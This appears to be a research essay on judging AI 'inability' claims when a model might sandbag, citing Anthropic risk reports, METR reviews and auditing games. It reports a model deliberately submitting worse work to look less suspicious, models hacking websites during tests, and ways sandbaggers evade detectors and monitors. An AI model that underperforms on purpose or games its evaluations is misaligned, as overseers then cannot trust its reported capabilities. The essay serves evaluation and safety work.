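The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives a reason for trusting some low scores that doesn't depend on models being bad at faking incompetence. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.6 to do well on maths and software tasks like those in its capability tests, and argues that this makes sandbagging on them unlikely. This is presumably because a model that held back in training would have earned less reward, so the training would have favoured its better attempts. Anthropic accepts that sandbagging is harder to rule out on tests of sabotage. The argument would also be weak for weapons tests, unless a developer trained its model to do well on those too.

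For some abilities, Anthropic no longer had low scores to rely on. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests of AI research that the tests could not rule out dangerous autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. A survey has an advantage over a test, because a model could mislead the staff only by holding back in their daily work, but GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research shows that this can happen.

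Anthropic's April risk update on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, did rely on the model being bad at faking incompetence. Anthropic had tested whether the model could act covertly, such as by completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. A low score on such a test is reassuring, so a misaligned model might underperform on purpose. Anthropic thought this unlikely, partly because Mythos Preview had done somewhat better than earlier models, in line with the trend. It doubted that the model could have adjusted its performance to fit that trend, especially without mentioning it in its reasoning.

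Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on another test, which required keeping a password secret through long conversations. Most of the shortfall came from one kind of attack, where the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply. Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. Anthropic could not rule out sandbagging, but it came close to stating the assumption that models fake incompetence clumsily: "At this capability level, we would expect a less precise sandbagging strategy."

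The assumption was reasonable at the time. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later, still missed its target scores badly when Gan and colleagues asked it to underperform one question at a time. But Anthropic's argument also depends on the model writing down its plans. A technical error let the reward calculation use Mythos Preview's private reasoning in 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. And in one transcript from a test of AI research ability, the model deliberately picked a worse submission from several unfairly good ones to look less suspicious. The model wrote down its reason, which supports Anthropic's view that Anthropic would see such plans. The transcript also shows that the model could think about how a score would look to its evaluators. Anthropic remained "moderately confident" in the results, though less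 so than for earlier models.

By the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader version of this assumption had become the first claim in the company's argument about misalignment: "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities." The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. It also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the August edition, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

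Outsiders have had limited ways to check the claim. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only the report can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't rerun a test to see whether the model held back.

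### The argument runs in a circle

The claim that a model can't fake weakness is itself an inability claim. An evaluator could test it by asking the model to fake weakness, but a model that fakes well could fail this test on purpose. The evaluator would then need evidence that the model was trying, and that evidence would face the same problem.

For example, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could perform a harmless action at a specific low rate. A model would need a similar skill to fake a target score one question at a time. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which suggests that it would also be bad at aiming for a believable score. If a sceptic asks whether the model did badly on purpose, and the developer replies that it couldn't have faked such a plausible failure, the developer is assuming what the test was supposed to show.

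Anthropic had some independent evidence for an ordinary explanation of the low score. When its staff reviewed the transcripts, they found that all the models tended to second-guess their method when it required them to act. The older models sometimes recovered and followed the method, but Mythos Preview did so much less often. This explanation doesn't assume that the model is bad at faking. But the evidence comes from the model's written reasoning, so it is only as reliable as that reasoning.

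A model might also score low on a test of faking because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, a point Kumari attributes to Anthropic in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model with good values could then look unable to deceive when it is only unwilling, and the ability would remain if someone later trained away the reluctance.

An evaluator can reduce the risk of a deliberately low score by testing the skills that faking requires on tasks that don't appear to be about faking. Anthropic considers its tests of reasoning without written working less vulnerable to sandbagging because they use straightforward problems, such as maths, and give the model no obvious reason to prefer a low score. An evaluator could similarly ask a model to predict which questions a weaker model would miss, as if to help design an exam. A high score would be a warning that the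 model may have a skill it needs to fake incompetence. The evaluator would still have to interpret a low score, but the model would have had less reason to aim for one.

### Training a copy to fake

A better reply to the circularity is to test whether the checks can catch faking, rather than whether the model can fake. The developer can run its own version of the auditing game on copies of the model. Because a red team trains the copies to underperform as convincingly as possible, the result doesn't depend on whether the original model shows what it can do.

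Anthropic's February report describes several exercises of this kind, though they covered many sorts of misbehaviour. In one, an automated auditing method identified 7 of 10 models whose prompts gave them odd or worrying behaviours. One of the three it missed was passively holding back on research, which Anthropic says could be confused with ordinary weakness. In another exercise, a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't explicitly trained the three models to hide the sabotage. Anthropic says it made extensive efforts to hide the bad behaviour in only one of its major exercises, which used a much weaker model, Haiku 3.5.

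Three catches out of three is also weak evidence of a high detection rate. A check that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about one time in twenty, so the result can't rule out a rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level. By the same standard, a developer would need 14 catches in a row to claim a detection rate of at least 80%, and 299 to claim 99%. These figures assume that the copies are independent. Twenty copies that the same team trained in the same way might all share a flaw that gives them away, and catching all twenty would then be little more evidence than catching one.

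Some circularity also remains. A model that is good at hiding its abilities might resist training meant to bring out this skill, so that the trained copies are worse at faking incompetence than the original could be. Resisting training seems much harder than deliberately failing a test, because training changes the model's weights directly. The developer can partly check for resistance by measuring how closely each copy matches the weaker model it learned from. But the exercise still tests only the kinds of faking that somebody thought of.

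If a copy gets past the checks, as Cedar did in the auditing game, the developer can no longer argue that its model can't fake incompetence convincingly. It can argue only that nobody taught the model to do so and that the model is unlikely to have learned by itself. This may well be true, but it is a claim about the model's training rather than the results of the checks. The developer has the training records to support it, while an outside evaluator usually has to take the developer's word.

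### What a clean check is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean check should change an evaluator's mind. Take some invented figures. Suppose that 2% of models like the suspect sandbag, and that a check catches 80% of sandbaggers and wrongly flags 10% of honest models. The probability that a model is sandbagging after it passes the check is:

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.0045, or 0.45%

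Suppose 200 of 10,000 models sandbag. The check passes 40 of the sandbaggers and 8,820 of the 9,800 honest models, so 40 of the 8,860 models that pass are sandbagging. The table shows the results if the check catches fewer sandbaggers but still flags 10% of honest models.

| Share of sandbaggers caught | Sandbaggers that pass, out of 200 | Probability of sandbagging after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.45% |
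| 50% | 100 | 1.1% |
| 15% | 170 | 1.9% |
| 10% | 180 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 190 | 2.1% |

If a check wrongly flags 10% of honest models and detects 80% of sandbaggers, a pass cuts the odds that a model is sandbagging to less than a quarter of what they were. If it detects only 15% of sandbaggers, a pass barely changes the odds. At 10%, the result is worthless because the check flags sandbaggers and honest models equally often. Below 10%, a pass slightly raises the odds, because sandbaggers pass more often than honest models. This could happen if sandbaggers had learned to look more normal than honest models do.

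A fall to 15% is quite realistic. Soopal and colleagues used retraining to defeat the detector, lowering its AUC from 0.978 to 0.560. If its scores for honest and sandbagged answers follow bell curves of equal width, then at a 10% false-positive rate it would catch about 94% of sandbagging before the retraining and about 14% after. The developer's paperwork might look the same in both cases, since it would record only that the model passed.

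As with C³, the starting figure matters just as much. If it is 20% instead of 2%, a pass lowers it to about 5% with the better check and 19% with the worse one. Nobody knows the right starting figure for a leading commercial model. A safety case can still include its starting figure, so a reader who disagrees can substitute another.

### Why clean checks don't multiply

A developer will probably run several checks, but multiplying their results is valid only if the checks are independent. Suppose that four independent checks each catch 80% of sandbaggers and wrongly flag 10% of honest models. A sandbagger would pass all four only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16% of the time, and an honest model would pass about 66% of the time. Four clean checks would then lower the probability of sandbagging from 2% to about 1 in 20,000.

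Now suppose that one sandbagger in five imitates a weaker model so well that no check ever flags it, and that every check catches all the others. Each check still catches exactly 80%. But the four checks all catch the same sandbaggers, so the good imitators pass all four, and 20% of sandbaggers get through instead of 0.16%. The probability of sandbagging after four clean checks is:

(0.02 × 0.20) / (0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.656) = 0.0062, or 0.62%

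This is more than a hundred times the figure for independent checks. It is also slightly higher than the 0.45% after one clean check, because the extra checks wrongly flag many honest models and none of the imitators. If the imitators set off false alarms as often as honest models do, the extra checks make no difference.

Real checks are likely to overlap like this when they all compare a model's answers with those of a genuinely weak model, because a model that imitates a weak one accurately can pass them all. A check that measures something else adds more evidence, as the probes did with Cedar.

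The developer should run every check on the same set of trained copies and count how many pass them all, rather than multiplying the separate pass rates. It should also count how many honest models fail at least one check. In the example with independent checks, about a third of honest models would fail at least one. Retesting flagged models until they pass would weaken the evidence further.

### Training the model to do its best

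A developer can also train the model to do its best on the test tasks and use the new score, without having to decide whether the model held back before. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct worked example of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that task. Such training was also the blue team's most effective way of detecting sandbaggers.

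Even so, the method is a poor way to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. This hardly matters for an inability argument, which has to establish what the model can do. The higher score is a better guide to that whether the model had been sandbagging, had misunderstood the format or had been given a bad prompt. Training therefore supports the last two claims in the argument, that the testers did a good job and that the model wasn't holding back. Training on one example is unlikely to teach a model much biology or hacking. Training on hundreds might, but the new score would then overstate the danger, which is safer than understating it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now.

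Someone has to supply the correct answers, which is hard if the model knows more than its testers. Ryd and colleagues (2026) used weaker supervisors to train models that were sandbagging, and recovered 88% to 99% of the models' performance. This is encouraging because evaluators will increasingly test models that can do things the evaluators can't.

One serious limit of the method is that a model can sandbag selectively. Taylor and colleagues found that training the sandbaggers on tasks where they weren't holding back did not remove the sandbagging elsewhere, and neither did training them not to refuse. The developer therefore needs examples of every kind of task that its safety case relies on. Training a model on software puzzles does little to support a low score on biology. An evaluator who omits one type of task could fail to remove the sandbagging on it, as the blue team did with Oak.

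The auditing game also used tests with clear correct answers. An evaluator can easily check whether a model has found the hidden string in a hacking puzzle. A long plan for making a new biological weapon is much harder to judge, and nobody should test one by carrying it out. A model could write a plan that impresses its graders but omits a step they don't know about, and training would then reward the flawed plan. Weaker supervisors may still help, but probably only if they can usually tell better work from worse.

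Training by trial and error is also limited because it can only strengthen answers the model actually gives. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in 100 attempts. In 64 attempts, there is a 47% chance of at least one correct answer for the training to reward. If the model is correct only once in 100,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.06%. If it never gives the right answer, training has nothing to reward, and the model's score stays low however long the training continues. Training on a worked example avoids this problem, but only if somebody can write one.

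A model that sandbags because of its own goals may also be harder to unlock than a password-locked one. It might do well during training, then hold back again when it recognises a real test. The developer can make the real test harder to recognise by making it as similar to training as possible.

Task-specific fine-tuning requires access that most outside evaluators don't have, and even developers don't always use it. In April, Anthropic said some risk of sandbagging remained for Mythos Preview, partly because it hadn't done this fine-tuning. Training a model to do its best on dangerous tasks also produces a more dangerous copy, which the developer has to guard or delete.

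### A claim that a low score can support

Suppose a model gets 22% of cyberattack tasks right, and its developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 60%. The developer trains the model on one correct example of each kind of task, and its score rises to 40% on 400 new tasks. Chance could account for about 4 points at the usual standard, so a cautious reading is that the model's true score is below 45%. The developer could then write:

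> In November 2026, we trained Model M on one correct example of each of four kinds of cyberattack task. It then scored 40% on 400 new tasks of these kinds. Allowing for chance, we estimate that it can solve fewer than 45% of such tasks, which is below our limit of 60%. It could use up to 100 million tokens per task and the tools listed in the appendix. Four checks for sandbagging found nothing. Together, they flagged 17 of 20 copies that a separate team had trained to hold back, and 6 of 30 honest models. We do not claim that Model M cannot hide its abilities. This result does not cover other kinds of attack, larger budgets, better tools or versions with further training.

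The statement relies mainly on the score after training, with the checks as additional support. It omits the original 22%, which is weak evidence of what the model can do. If 2% of such models sandbag and the checks catch them at the rate they caught the trained copies (17 out of 20), a model that passes has about a 0.4% chance of sandbagging. With only 20 copies, the true detection rate could be as low as 66%, which would raise that chance to about 0.9%. Both figures assume that a real sandbagger would be no harder to catch than the trained copies.

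A developer that can't train the model in this way, or an evaluator with no access to the weights, should claim only that they didn't find the ability with the prompts, tools and budget they used. This is useful, but it isn't enough to justify lighter safeguards when a mistake could be catastrophic.

The safety case then needs support besides the score. Kumari reports that Anthropic intends to keep lines of argument that don't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models while people use them. Monitoring can fail too. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic noticed its models hacking real websites during tests only when it carried out a large retrospective review.

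### When the claim should expire

A claim based on a low score applies to one version of a model under certain conditions, so developers should state in advance what would invalidate it, most clearly a change to the model itself. Anthropic (2025) set conditions in its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 under which the conclusions would also cover later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Further training by a customer should also invalidate the claim, since a few good examples may be enough to bring out a hidden ability.

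Better tools can make a claim out of date without any change to the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to make a program run faster. With new supporting software, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, more than twice what it managed with the standard set-up. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work. The claim should therefore expire if anyone, inside or outside the developer, gets much better results from the same model.

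The claim should also expire if a new kind of trained copy gets past the checks, because the detection rate in the safety case would then be wrong. The same applies if the checks rely on the model's written reasoning and that reasoning becomes less informative.

Growing awareness of being tested is a less definite warning. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readings suggested this awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The figure doesn't show that the model sandbags, and the audits didn't test dangerous capabilities. But a rise like this is a good reason to repeat the checks on the new model rather than carry over the old results.

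Finally, the claim needs a fixed end date, because the developer may not notice any of these changes. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, which may be too slow for a model close to a threshold. Its August report covered models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July. The claim should expire sooner when a model's score is closer to the limit.
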